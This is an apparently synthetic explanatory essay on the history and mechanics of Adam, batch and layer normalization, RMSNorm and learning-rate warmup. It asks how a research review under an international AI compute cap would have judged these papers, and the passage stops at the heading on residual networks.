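# Adam, Normalization, Residual Connections and Warmup: How Modest Training Techniques Came to Support Large Models, and How a Research Review Would Have Classified Them

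## Why deep networks were hard to train, and why anyone would review the research

Adam, layer normalization, residual connections and learning-rate warmup are four techniques for training neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern image recognition and language models. Researchers published them between 2014 and 2017, mostly to make training faster or more stable, and all four became standard in training very large models. They matter for AI policy because some proposals for slowing AI development would restrict research as well as computing power. A body enforcing such a rule would have to decide whether papers like these were harmless or should be restricted. We know how these four techniques turned out from about ten years of later use, which a reviewer would not have for a paper submitted today.

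### How a network learns

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of numbers, adds an offset to each result, and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The table entries and offsets are the network's parameters, also called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

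Training is the search for parameter values that give a low training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. If raising a parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.003, its gradient entry is 3, so the parameter should go down, and the learning rate sets how far. With a learning rate of 0.01, it drops by 0.03 and the loss should fall by about 0.09. With a learning rate of 10, it would drop by 30, far outside the range where a slope of 3 is a useful estimate, and the resulting loss would be unpredictable.

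Backpropagation computes the gradient. It runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and then works backward from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to pass an error signal from each layer to the one before it. One backward pass gives the gradient's entry for every parameter.

Running the whole dataset through the network before every change would take far too long, so engineers estimate the gradient from a batch, a small sample of the data. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the plain rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in a form that amounts to this:

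new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

Most people add momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one. A larger batch can speed up training because it lets more processors share the work of each step. Goyal and colleagues increased the batch from 256 images on 8 processors to 8,192 images on 256 processors.

### The trouble with depth

The backward sweep multiplies the error signal by some factor at every layer, so small departures from 1 compound. If each of 100 layers multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it remains. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold. Even a factor of 0.99 shrinks it to 37 per cent of its original size, and a factor of 1.01 makes it 2.7 times as large. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. The values passed forward through the network can shrink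 or grow in the same way.

The damage comes from using one learning rate for the whole network. When the first layer's gradient is 0.00003 times the size of the last layer's, a learning rate that suits the last layer barely changes the first, and a rate large enough to train the first layer destabilizes the last. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a single-weight loss that is nearly flat for weights between −0.8 and 0.8 and very steep above 1.2. An optimizer that starts at −1 moves slowly across the flat region, and no single step size works well in both regions.

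The 0.9 arithmetic is a worst case because it assumes the same bias at every layer. In a feedforward network, where data passes once through a stack of different layers, each layer starts with different random weights, so some layers stretch the signal while others shrink it. If each layer multiplies the signal by 0.9 or by its inverse, about 1.11, with equal odds, then after 100 layers the signal has typically grown or shrunk by a factor of about three. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, worked out how to scale the starting weights so that the signal has no drift up or down. The logarithm of its size then follows a random walk whose spread grows only with the square root of the depth. Their calculation applies to the weights before training changes them, but their experiments on handwritten digits and speech suggested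 that a good start was enough to keep the gradients useful later on.

This cancellation does not happen in recurrent networks. They read a text one word at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so a bias in the weights repeats with each word. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) wrote *Layer Normalization* mainly with these networks in mind.

By the end of 2015, well-scaled starting weights and batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network using averages over the batch, had largely solved the problem of vanishing gradients in image networks. Deeper networks still did worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the 34-layer one made more errors on the training images throughout training. This was strange because a 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one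 and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so a solution at least as good existed that the optimizer did not find. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem. He and colleagues checked the gradients, found them a healthy size, and concluded that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. They left finding the cause to future work.

The 2021 textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls this effect degradation and counts it, in principle, as a major limit on building larger models. If added layers make a network worse and longer training does not fix the problem, a laboratory with more computing power cannot make good use of it by adding more layers.

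### Four techniques in one block

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) replaced the single step size with a separate one for each parameter, computed from running averages of that parameter's recent gradients and of their squares. As a result, even a parameter with consistently tiny gradients can move at a useful pace.

He and colleagues proposed residual connections as a remedy for degradation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. The layer can easily copy its input unchanged by making the correction zero, and the error signal also has a path backward that avoids the layer's multiplication.

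Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values inside a layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, separately for each example. The next operation therefore receives values of a standard size, however large or small they had become, apart from an adjustment that the network learns.

Warmup starts training with a very small learning rate and raises it over the first steps, while the network is changing fastest. He and colleagues used a crude version for about 400 steps to get a 110-layer network to start learning, and Goyal and colleagues proposed raising the rate gradually when training with large batches.

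All four techniques came together in the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and passes the lists through a stack of similar blocks. A basic block has two sub-layers. The attention sub-layer lets each position draw information from other positions, and the feed-forward sub-layer then processes each position on its own. Every sub-layer has a residual connection around it and a normalization step attached.

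Where the normalization sits has changed since 2017. In the original layout, which people now call post-norm, the block adds the sub-layer's output to its input and normalizes the sum. In the pre-norm layout it normalizes only the copy that goes into the sub-layer. With x for what enters the block and y for what leaves it, the two versions are:

| Layout | Attention step | Feed-forward step |
|---|---|---|
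| Post-norm | h = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x)) | y = LayerNorm(h + FeedForward(h)) |
| Pre-norm | h = x + Attention(LayerNorm(x)) | y = h + FeedForward(LayerNorm(h)) |

In the pre-norm version, the main path from the bottom of the network to the top consists only of additions. Its values grow with depth, and the network normalizes them once more before making its prediction. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) analyses this layout and says its scope covers most current decoders, the type of transformer that generates text. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) writes the block of a language model in the same form and points out that every weight table in the block therefore receives inputs of about the same size. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most language models now normalize with RMSNorm, a variant that takes less computation and rescales values without first subtracting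 their mean. The LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use it.

Adam and warmup sit outside the block, in the training loop. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of text and run it forward through all the blocks. The residual connections and normalization steps act here.
2. Compute the loss, then backpropagate through the same blocks to get the gradient.
3. Look up the learning rate for this step. Vaswani and colleagues raised it in a straight line for the first 4,000 steps, so that step 400 used a tenth of the peak rate, and lowered it slowly afterwards.
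4. Let Adam turn the gradient and the learning rate into a change for each parameter, and start again.

The base model in that paper went through the loop 100,000 times, so warmup took up 4 per cent of training. Warmup also leaves no component in the finished model. The model's code includes the normalization steps and residual connections, since the model needs them every time it runs, but nothing comparable would show which optimizer or learning-rate schedule had produced the weights.

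Whether a transformer needs any one of the four techniques can depend on the rest of its training recipe. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #17*, from the AI research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, claims that removing any one of them makes training unstable and often ruins it. That is too strong as a general rule, since the tutorial also describes transformers that train without layer normalization when their starting weights are specially scaled. The need for warmup also depends on the other parts of the recipe. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm transformer to translate German into English. It scored about 34 with warmup and 8.45 without it on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. When they moved the normalization to the pre-norm position, they got comparable results without warmup. A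 removal experiment (training a model with one part taken out) therefore tests a technique only in combination with the parts the experimenter kept.

### Why a cap on compute leads to rules about research

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It appeals to people who want to limit AI development because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors can count. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

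A cap of this kind becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that rate held, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 cap in a little over four years, and regulators would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips and eventually ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, or from an approach to AI that needs far less compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research too, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible and to allow safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars.

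Somebody then has to decide which research counts, and the compute threshold doesn't help. By the figures in Vaswani and colleagues' paper, the larger of the original transformers took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the amount at which monitoring would begin. An inspector counting chips would have had no reason to look at it, so only a reviewer reading the work could have caught it. The same is true of a new optimizer or a new place to put a normalization step.

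Training techniques can weaken a cap in two ways, and a reviewer would need to watch for both. A faster optimizer reaches the same loss with fewer operations, and a reviewer can measure that saving on a small model. A technique that makes deep networks trainable changes what extra compute can achieve, but an experiment on a shallow network may show little of this effect. For example, Kaiming He and colleagues found that their 18-layer networks were about equally accurate with and without residual connections.

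The case for reviewing research on Adam, normalization, residual connections and warmup depends on whether large models need these techniques or could have used other methods at a similar cost, and on whether a reviewer could have known the answer at publication. If substitutes were readily available, blocking a paper would have caused little delay. If a technique was essential but looked like a dozen other training tricks when it was published, a rule strict enough to stop it would have had to stop the others too. Models trained since then can help show whether the techniques are needed, but only the papers themselves and other work published by that time can show what a reviewer could have known.

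## What the Adam and warmup papers claimed

Kingma and Ba presented Adam in December 2014 as a practical optimizer. In their abstract they describe it as simple to implement and say it needs little computation, memory or tuning. They recommend it for noisy gradients, for sparse (mostly zero) gradients and for a loss that shifts during training. A reviewer worried about scale might have noticed that they call the method "well suited for problems that are large in terms of data and/or parameters". They do not discuss in the abstract what the trained models might be able to do. They kept revising the paper until January 2017, so the current wording may differ in places from what a reviewer would have read in 2014.

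### How Adam takes a step

Adam stores two numbers for every parameter: m, a running average of its gradient, and v, a running average of its squared gradient. With g for the parameter's current gradient and t for the number of the step, each step goes as follows:

1. m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × g
2. v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × g²
3. m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. new parameter = old parameter − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

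Here α is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these values, m mostly reflects about the last ten gradients, and v about the last thousand.

Line 3 is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are far too low at first. If the typical squared gradient stays constant, v on average reaches only a fraction 1 − β₂ᵗ of it after t steps, so dividing by that fraction corrects the estimate. The fraction is 0.001 after one step and about 0.63 after a thousand.

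Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 3 on the first batch and 1 on the second. Adam's arithmetic at the default settings is then:

| | Step 1 (g = 3) | Step 2 (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| m | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 |
| v | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 | 0.999 × 0.009 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.009991 |
| m̂ | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 0.37 / 0.19 = 1.947 |
| v̂ | 0.009 / 0.001 = 9 | 0.009991 / 0.001999 = 4.998 |
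| Change in the parameter | −0.001 × 3 / 3 = −0.001 | −0.001 × 1.947 / 2.236 = −0.00087 |

On the first step m̂ is the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so their ratio is just the gradient's sign. A parameter with a gradient of 0.0003 would also have moved by almost exactly 0.001. Under plain SGD the first parameter would have moved 10,000 times as far as the second.

Later steps depend on whether the gradients agree. If the second gradient had been −3 instead of 1, m̂ would have dropped to about −0.16 while √v̂ stayed at 3, and the parameter would have moved back by only 0.00005. Kingma and Ba consider this desirable because conflicting gradients mean that the right direction is uncertain. They also point out that the learning rate roughly limits the size of every step, which makes a suitable rate easier to choose in advance. At the default settings, the strict limit is about 3.2 times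 the learning rate and applies to a parameter whose gradient has been zero on every earlier step.

At the very start of training, Adam moves every parameter with a gradient well above ε by nearly the full learning rate, based on a single batch. The Adam paper does not dwell on this consequence. Warmup makes these early steps small, and theorists later studied this link.

### What Adam took from earlier optimizers

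Kingma and Ba say they designed Adam to combine the advantages of two existing methods. AdaGrad, which John Duchi and colleagues published in 2011, divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. A parameter tied to a rare word usually has a gradient of zero, so its sum stays small and it takes a large step when the word appears. But the sum never falls, so the steps of frequently used parameters keep shrinking. RMSProp, which Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in a 2012 lecture for an online course, replaces the sum with a running average, so old gradients gradually lose their influence.

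Adam uses RMSProp's running average of squared gradients and adds a running average of the gradients, plus the bias correction. Averaging the gradients had a precedent, since Alex Graves had used RMSProp with momentum in 2013. His version applied momentum to the gradients after rescaling them, whereas Adam averages the raw gradients and rescales the result.

The bias correction matters because it limits the size of the first steps. Without it, the first step in the example would have been 3.2 times the learning rate, or 32 times if β₁ were also set to zero, as in basic RMSProp. When Kingma and Ba removed the correction while training a small image-generating network, values of β₂ close to 1 made training unstable in the first few passes through the data. With the correction, Adam did as well as RMSProp or better at every setting they tried.

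Because Adam built on earlier methods, a reviewer could have achieved only a limited amount by blocking the paper. Without Adam, researchers at the end of 2014 could still have used RMSProp with momentum, and could have avoided much of the instability early in training by lowering β₂ or starting with a smaller learning rate.

### Small models and mixed results

The experiments covered standard tasks of the time:

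| Task | Model | Adam's result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression on 784 pixel values | About as fast as SGD with momentum; both beat AdaGrad |
| Film reviews, represented by 10,000 common words | Logistic regression | As fast as AdaGrad; both far ahead of SGD with momentum |
| Handwritten digits | Network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units | Faster than the other optimizers |
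| Small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) | Convolutional image network with three convolution stages | Slightly better than SGD with momentum |

Kingma and Ba describe these experiments as using "large models and datasets". Based on its layer sizes, the two-hidden-layer network had about 1.8 million parameters. The larger of the two main transformers of 2017 had 213 million, roughly 120 times as many.

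A reviewer would have learned the most from the photograph result, because image recognition was then a leading application of deep learning. Adam's advantage there was marginal. After a few passes through the data, v̂ had shrunk almost to zero and ε dominated the denominator, so Adam's per-parameter adaptation contributed little. Its main benefit was removing the need to choose a separate learning rate by hand for each type of layer. Adam beat SGD with momentum most clearly on sparse word data, where AdaGrad did just as well.

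### A proof with a mistake in it

Kingma and Ba also offered a mathematical guarantee about Adam's regret, which is the total loss Adam incurs over a run minus the total loss of the best fixed parameter values chosen with hindsight. They argued that Adam's average regret shrinks towards zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee covered only convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys to get stuck in. They acknowledged that the analysis does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

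Adam's convergence proof was wrong even for convex losses. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) traced the error to an assumption that a parameter's effective learning rate, α divided by the square root of v, never rises. That assumption holds for AdaGrad and for SGD with a shrinking learning rate, but Adam's effective rate can rise because v falls once a large gradient fades from the average.

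Their counterexample has a single parameter x, confined between −1 and 1. On every third step the loss is C times x, with C greater than 2, and on the other two steps it is −x. With C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to x, so the best value is −1. SGD gets there because in each cycle it moves x down by 3 learning rates and up by 2. They set Adam's β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), here 0.1. Once v settles into a cycle, the large gradient moves x down by only about 1.05 learning rates, since Adam divides it by a number almost as large as itself. The two small gradients move x up by about 0.76 and 0.97. The net movement is upward, so x ends at +1, the worst allowed value.

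A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the default of 0.999, and Reddi and colleagues agree that larger values help in practice. But they proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ in the usual range, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. Their fix, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate cannot rise. In preliminary tests, it did as well as Adam or better.

Mathematicians are still studying whether Adam converges. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) cites both a "very simple" example of divergence from 2023 and a paper whose title states that Adam can converge with its update rule unmodified. The error in the 2014 proof mattered little in practice. A reviewer who checked the proof line by line could have found it and still learned almost nothing about how Adam would perform on a neural network.

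### Doubts about quality, and the repair of weight decay

A more practical objection came from Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*. They asked whether networks trained with Adam, RMSProp or AdaGrad do as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. They compared the optimizers on four tasks, tuning the learning rate of each with similar effort:

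- On CIFAR-10 photographs, SGD reached a test error of 7.65 per cent. The best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60 per cent.
- When predicting the next character of *War and Peace*, SGD had the lowest test loss, with RMSProp close behind.
- On one sentence-parsing task, Adam reached its best score of 91.11 out of 100 after 6 passes through the data. SGD needed 18 passes to match it but went on to 91.24.
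- On a second parsing task, Adam had one of the best results on the training data and the worst on held-out data.

Wilson and colleagues also built an artificial classification problem to show how this can happen. One feature of each example gives the correct label, two features are always the same, and several more appear only in that example. SGD gives most weight to the feature that gives the label. The adaptive methods give the features weights of equal size and fit the training examples perfectly, but they put every new example in the same class.

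"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" concluded that practitioners should reconsider adaptive methods. It noted that Adam nevertheless "remains incredibly popular" and said the reason was unclear. A reviewer in May 2017 could therefore have cited a careful study to support treating Adam as a convenience that might make models slightly worse. The study did not cover transformers, which appeared a month later. Researchers would later repeat the comparison on them.

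Part of the gap may have come from how software combined Adam with weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which discourages the network from using large weights to fit noise in the training data. Programmers usually implemented it as L2 regularization, adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the squared weights, which adds a term λ × weight to each weight's gradient. For SGD the two methods are equivalent once λ is adjusted for the learning rate. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they are not equivalent for Adam, because Adam divides the extra term by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. If one weight has typical gradients of 1 and another of 0.01, the penalty shrinks the first about 100 times less than the second.

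Their solution, AdamW, takes the shrinkage out of the division. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the last line of the algorithm becomes:

new weight = old weight − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − α × λ × old weight

The guide gives 0.1 as a typical λ for training large language models. At Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, that shrinks each weight by 0.01 per cent per step.

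On two image datasets, with networks of up to 25.6 million parameters, Loshchilov and Hutter found that the change cut Adam's test error by a relative 15 per cent or so. That made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum, and they hoped people would no longer need to switch between the two. Versions of the change soon became available for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries. The change does not address the artificial example that Wilson and colleagues constructed, which involves no weight decay. But three years after Adam was published, changing one line of the algorithm could close much of a gap that other researchers had attributed to adaptive optimizers in general, which shows how unsettled the evidence was.

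Adam already adapts the step of each parameter, so people often left its overall learning rate fixed. Loshchilov and Hutter also found that varying the overall rate during training, which warmup also does, still improved Adam substantially.

### Warmup: from a workaround to a formula

The early papers that used warmup were about other things. Kaiming He and colleagues used it in 2015 to start training one very deep network, but their abstract does not mention it, so a reviewer screening abstracts would have missed it. Goyal and colleagues, who included He, later named this version constant warmup. It uses a low, fixed learning rate at the start, then jumps to the normal one.

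"Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD", from June 2017, was the first of these papers to treat warmup in full, as part of its work on large batches. When each batch is 32 times as large, training takes a thirty-second as many steps. To compensate, the paper multiplies the learning rate by the same factor, which it calls the linear scaling rule. This works because 32 small steps add up to about the same movement as one step 32 times as long, provided the gradient hardly changes along the way. Early in training the network changes fast, so this condition fails and the long step can go badly wrong. The paper therefore uses warmup, which it describes as "using less aggressive learning rates at the start of training".

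They tested it on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and ran each version five times:

| Batch size | Peak learning rate | Warmup | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | None | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | None | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Constant: 0.1, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual: 0.1 rising to 3.2 | 23.74% |

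Constant warmup did worse than no warmup, because the training error spiked when the learning rate jumped and never fully recovered. Gradual warmup raised the rate by a small fixed amount at every step for the first 5 of 90 passes through the data, or about 780 steps. It brought the error to within 0.14 percentage points of the small-batch result. The scaling rule mattered far more than warmup, since the error was 41.67 per cent with the large batch and the old learning rate of 0.1. The error began to rise with batches larger than about 8,000 images, and training failed altogether beyond about 64,000.

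Goyal and colleagues open their introduction with the words "Scale matters", and they say their system makes it possible to train on billions of images a day. But their method shortens training without reducing the computation it takes. Training ResNet-50 took 29 hours on 8 processors and 1 hour on 256, so the total rose from 232 processor-hours to about 256. The large saving in time would have mattered to a regulator worried about how fast a laboratory can run its next experiment, but it would not have shown up under a cap on total training compute.

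By November, Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, had cut training time to 15 minutes with 1,024 processors and batches of about 32,000 images. Their methods included a slow-start learning rate schedule and a warmup phase based on RMSProp. The accuracy was 74.9 per cent, slightly below Goyal and colleagues' result, and training again took 256 processor-hours in total.

The transformer paper appeared in the same month as the one-hour result, and Vaswani and colleagues do not cite it. They put warmup into a single formula, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token:

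learning rate = d^(−0.5) × the smaller of step^(−0.5) and step × 4,000^(−1.5)

The second term is the smaller one during the 4,000 warmup steps. After that the first term takes over, and the rate falls with the square root of the step number. For the base model, with d = 512, this gives:

| Step | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000017 |
| 4,000 (the peak) | 0.00070 |
| 100,000 (the end of training) | 0.00014 |

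The learning rate at the first step is 1/4,000 of its peak. The formula also adjusts for model size, so the peak falls to 0.00049 in the bigger transformer, where d is 1,024.

Vaswani and colleagues give no reason for any of this. They describe the schedule as "increasing the learning rate linearly" for the first steps and add, "We used *warmup_steps* = 4000". Also without explanation, they change Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 0.98, so that v reflects roughly the last 50 gradients. Later, to find out which parts of the model matter, they vary the number of layers and attention heads, the widths, and the way of marking word order, but they leave Adam and warmup unchanged in every version. A reviewer could therefore have read the whole paper and not learned that the network might train badly without warmup.

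### Later recognition and the question of scale

Adam's standing rose well after publication. It appeared as a poster at the 2015 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), according to the reference list of *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. Ten years later, the conference gave it the Test of Time award after the chairs reviewed all the papers from 2015. ICLR (2025) said Adam had "revolutionized neural network training" through faster convergence and more stable training. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) calls it probably the best-known method for training deep networks besides SGD. Adam's 2014 abstract had already claimed the same kind of benefit that the award citation describes, but by 2025 more people were using it, and on different problems.

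A reviewer could not have predicted from the original papers' remarks about size that these techniques would come to support large models. Kingma and Ba said that Adam suited large problems, but they did not test whether its advantage grew or shrank as models got bigger. Vaswani and colleagues found, as they had expected, that "bigger models are better", but they did not ask whether larger models depended more than smaller ones on the optimizer or warmup. Goyal and colleagues used the strongest language about scale, but their experiments trained image networks using plain SGD with momentum and left the total amount of computation roughly unchanged. A reviewer judging by stated ambition would have worried most about their paper and much less about Adam.

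## What the normalization and residual-connection papers claimed

The inventors of normalization and residual connections made bolder claims than Kingma and Ba made for Adam. The earliest of the normalization papers, from February 2015, introduced batch normalization. Large language models do not use it, but layer normalization began as an attempt to fix its weaknesses, and the first residual networks relied on it.

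### Batch normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, blamed slow training on what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever the early layers change, the later layers receive inputs with a different mean and spread, and have to adjust all over again. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore held the mean and spread fixed. For each unit (each number that a layer computes), batch normalization collects the unit's values for all the examples in the batch and applies:

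normalized value = (value − batch mean) / √(batch variance + ε)

output = γ × normalized value + β

As in Adam, ε only prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss.

They tested the method on Inception, an image network with 13.6 million parameters, using the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset:

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
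|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalization alone accounts for a factor of only 2.3 in the "14 times fewer training steps" reported in the abstract. The rest came from changes such as the higher learning rate and a weaker penalty on large weights, but some of those changes depended on batch normalization. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate fivefold without it, the parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

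The method's weakness is that the output for one example depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 4 and 10 for the four images in a batch. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the first image's value becomes (2 − 5) / 3 = −1. If the fourth image had produced −2 instead of 10, the mean would have been 2 and the first image's value would have become 0, with no change to the first image. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this dependence helped the network do well on new images. But it causes problems with small batches, and *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that the method cannot be used with a batch of one. The only value is then also the mean, so the normalized value is always zero.

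Ioffe and Szegedy left recurrent networks to future work. They also considered computing the mean and spread from a single example, as some earlier researchers had done, but rejected this because it discards the overall size of that example's values. Layer normalization, introduced seventeen months later, computes both from a single example.

### Layer normalization

Ba and colleagues kept the arithmetic of batch normalization but took the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer, for one example at a time. With aᵢ for the value of unit i before the layer's non-linear function, and H for the number of units:

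μ = (a₁ + … + a_H) / H

σ = √(((a₁ − μ)² + … + (a_H − μ)²) / H)

outputᵢ = gᵢ × (aᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

The network learns the gains gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, which start at 1 and 0. Suppose the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10 are now the values of four units for one example:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Minus the mean (5) | −3 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Divided by the standard deviation (3) | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |

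Multiplying all four inputs by 10, or adding 100 to each, would leave the last row unchanged. This stops the values in a recurrent network from growing or shrinking word after word. Batch normalization is awkward in recurrent networks because it seems to need separate averages for each position in the text, and it has none for positions beyond the longest training example.

Ba and colleagues tried layer normalization on six tasks, the first five of them with recurrent networks:

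| Task | Result with layer normalization |
|---|---|
| Matching photographs with captions | Best validation result in 60% of the time, with slightly better final scores |
| Answering questions about news articles | Faster and more accurate than no normalization or batch normalization |
| Learning general-purpose representations of sentences | Faster, and better on all the follow-up tests after a million steps |
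| Generating images of handwritten digits | Almost twice as fast, with nearly the same final result |
| Generating handwriting as pen strokes | Much faster, with a comparable final result |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Faster than batch normalization, and still reliable with batches of four |

*Layer Normalization* (2016) reported that in preliminary tests on convolutional networks, the usual design for images, layer normalization was faster than no normalization, but batch normalization performed better. The paper suggested that units that respond to the edge of an image rarely switch on, so using the same mean and spread for them as for the other units makes little sense, and it called for more research. In October 2016, *Streaming Normalization* described layer normalization as a simple technique for online and recurrent learning that did not work well with convolutional networks.

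Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, later found that layer normalization made a network less accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error was 8.96 per cent without normalization, 8.25 per cent with batch normalization and 10.49 per cent with layer normalization. A reviewer who judged layer normalization by its image-recognition results would have had little reason to restrict it.

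Even on recurrent networks, the savings from layer normalization depend on whether one counts steps or time. Zhang and Sennrich found that it roughly halved the number of steps needed to train a recurrent translation model. But each step took 67 per cent longer in their TensorFlow version, so the total time fell by only about a sixth. In their PyTorch version each step took twice as long, which would cancel a saving of that size. Ba and colleagues had seen no significant slowdown per step in their sentence experiment, provided they used a particular memory-management library. These differences come largely from software, so a reviewer estimating the saving in 2016 could have got very different answers for the same method.

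"Layer Normalization" seems never to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. The paper lists no venue, and Zhang and Sennrich still cited it as a preprint in 2019, while giving conference details for batch normalization. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the paper was never formally published, a review system run by journals and conferences could have missed layer normalization altogether, since anyone could read and use the preprint.

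To a reviewer in July 2016, layer normalization would also have looked like one proposal among many. Diederik Kingma, one of Adam's inventors, and Tim Salimans had published weight normalization five months earlier. It rescales the weights instead of the values passing through the network, so it does not depend on the batch either. Other groups were adapting batch normalization to recurrent networks. Zhang and Sennrich later found that weight normalization trained their translation model more slowly than layer normalization and gave worse translations, but the reviewer did not have that comparison.

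### RMSNorm

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that layer normalization worked because it fixed the size of the values, and that subtracting the mean contributed little. Their RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

outputᵢ = gᵢ × aᵢ / √((a₁² + … + a_H²) / H)

For the inputs 2, 4, 4 and 10, the root mean square is √34, or about 5.83, and the outputs are 0.34, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.71. Multiplying the inputs by 10 still leaves the outputs unchanged. Adding 100 to each input now changes the outputs to 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.05, and the differences between the units almost disappear.

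This drawback did not show up in Zhang and Sennrich's tests. A transformer translating English into German scored 26.8 BLEU with RMSNorm and 26.6 with layer normalization on one test set, and 27.7 with both on another. Without normalization, the same transformer failed to train. RMSNorm cut training time by 7 to 9 per cent in the transformer and by up to 64 per cent in other models. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that leaving the mean free can make the range of a layer's outputs less stable. But in a translation model that Zhang and Sennrich tested, the mean was steadier with RMSNorm than with no normalization, even though RMSNorm does not control the mean.

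Very large models were using RMSNorm within a few years. Raschka, in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, cites Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters and 80 layers. He explains that developers prefer both layer normalization and RMSNorm to batch normalization because neither depends on the batch size or requires processors to synchronize their averages. Ba and colleagues made a similar point in their 2016 introduction, writing that batch normalization cannot be applied to "extremely large distributed models where the minibatches have to be small". They did not train such a model themselves; the handwriting network had about 3.7 million weights, and their longest run trained a sentence encoder for a month.

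### Residual networks

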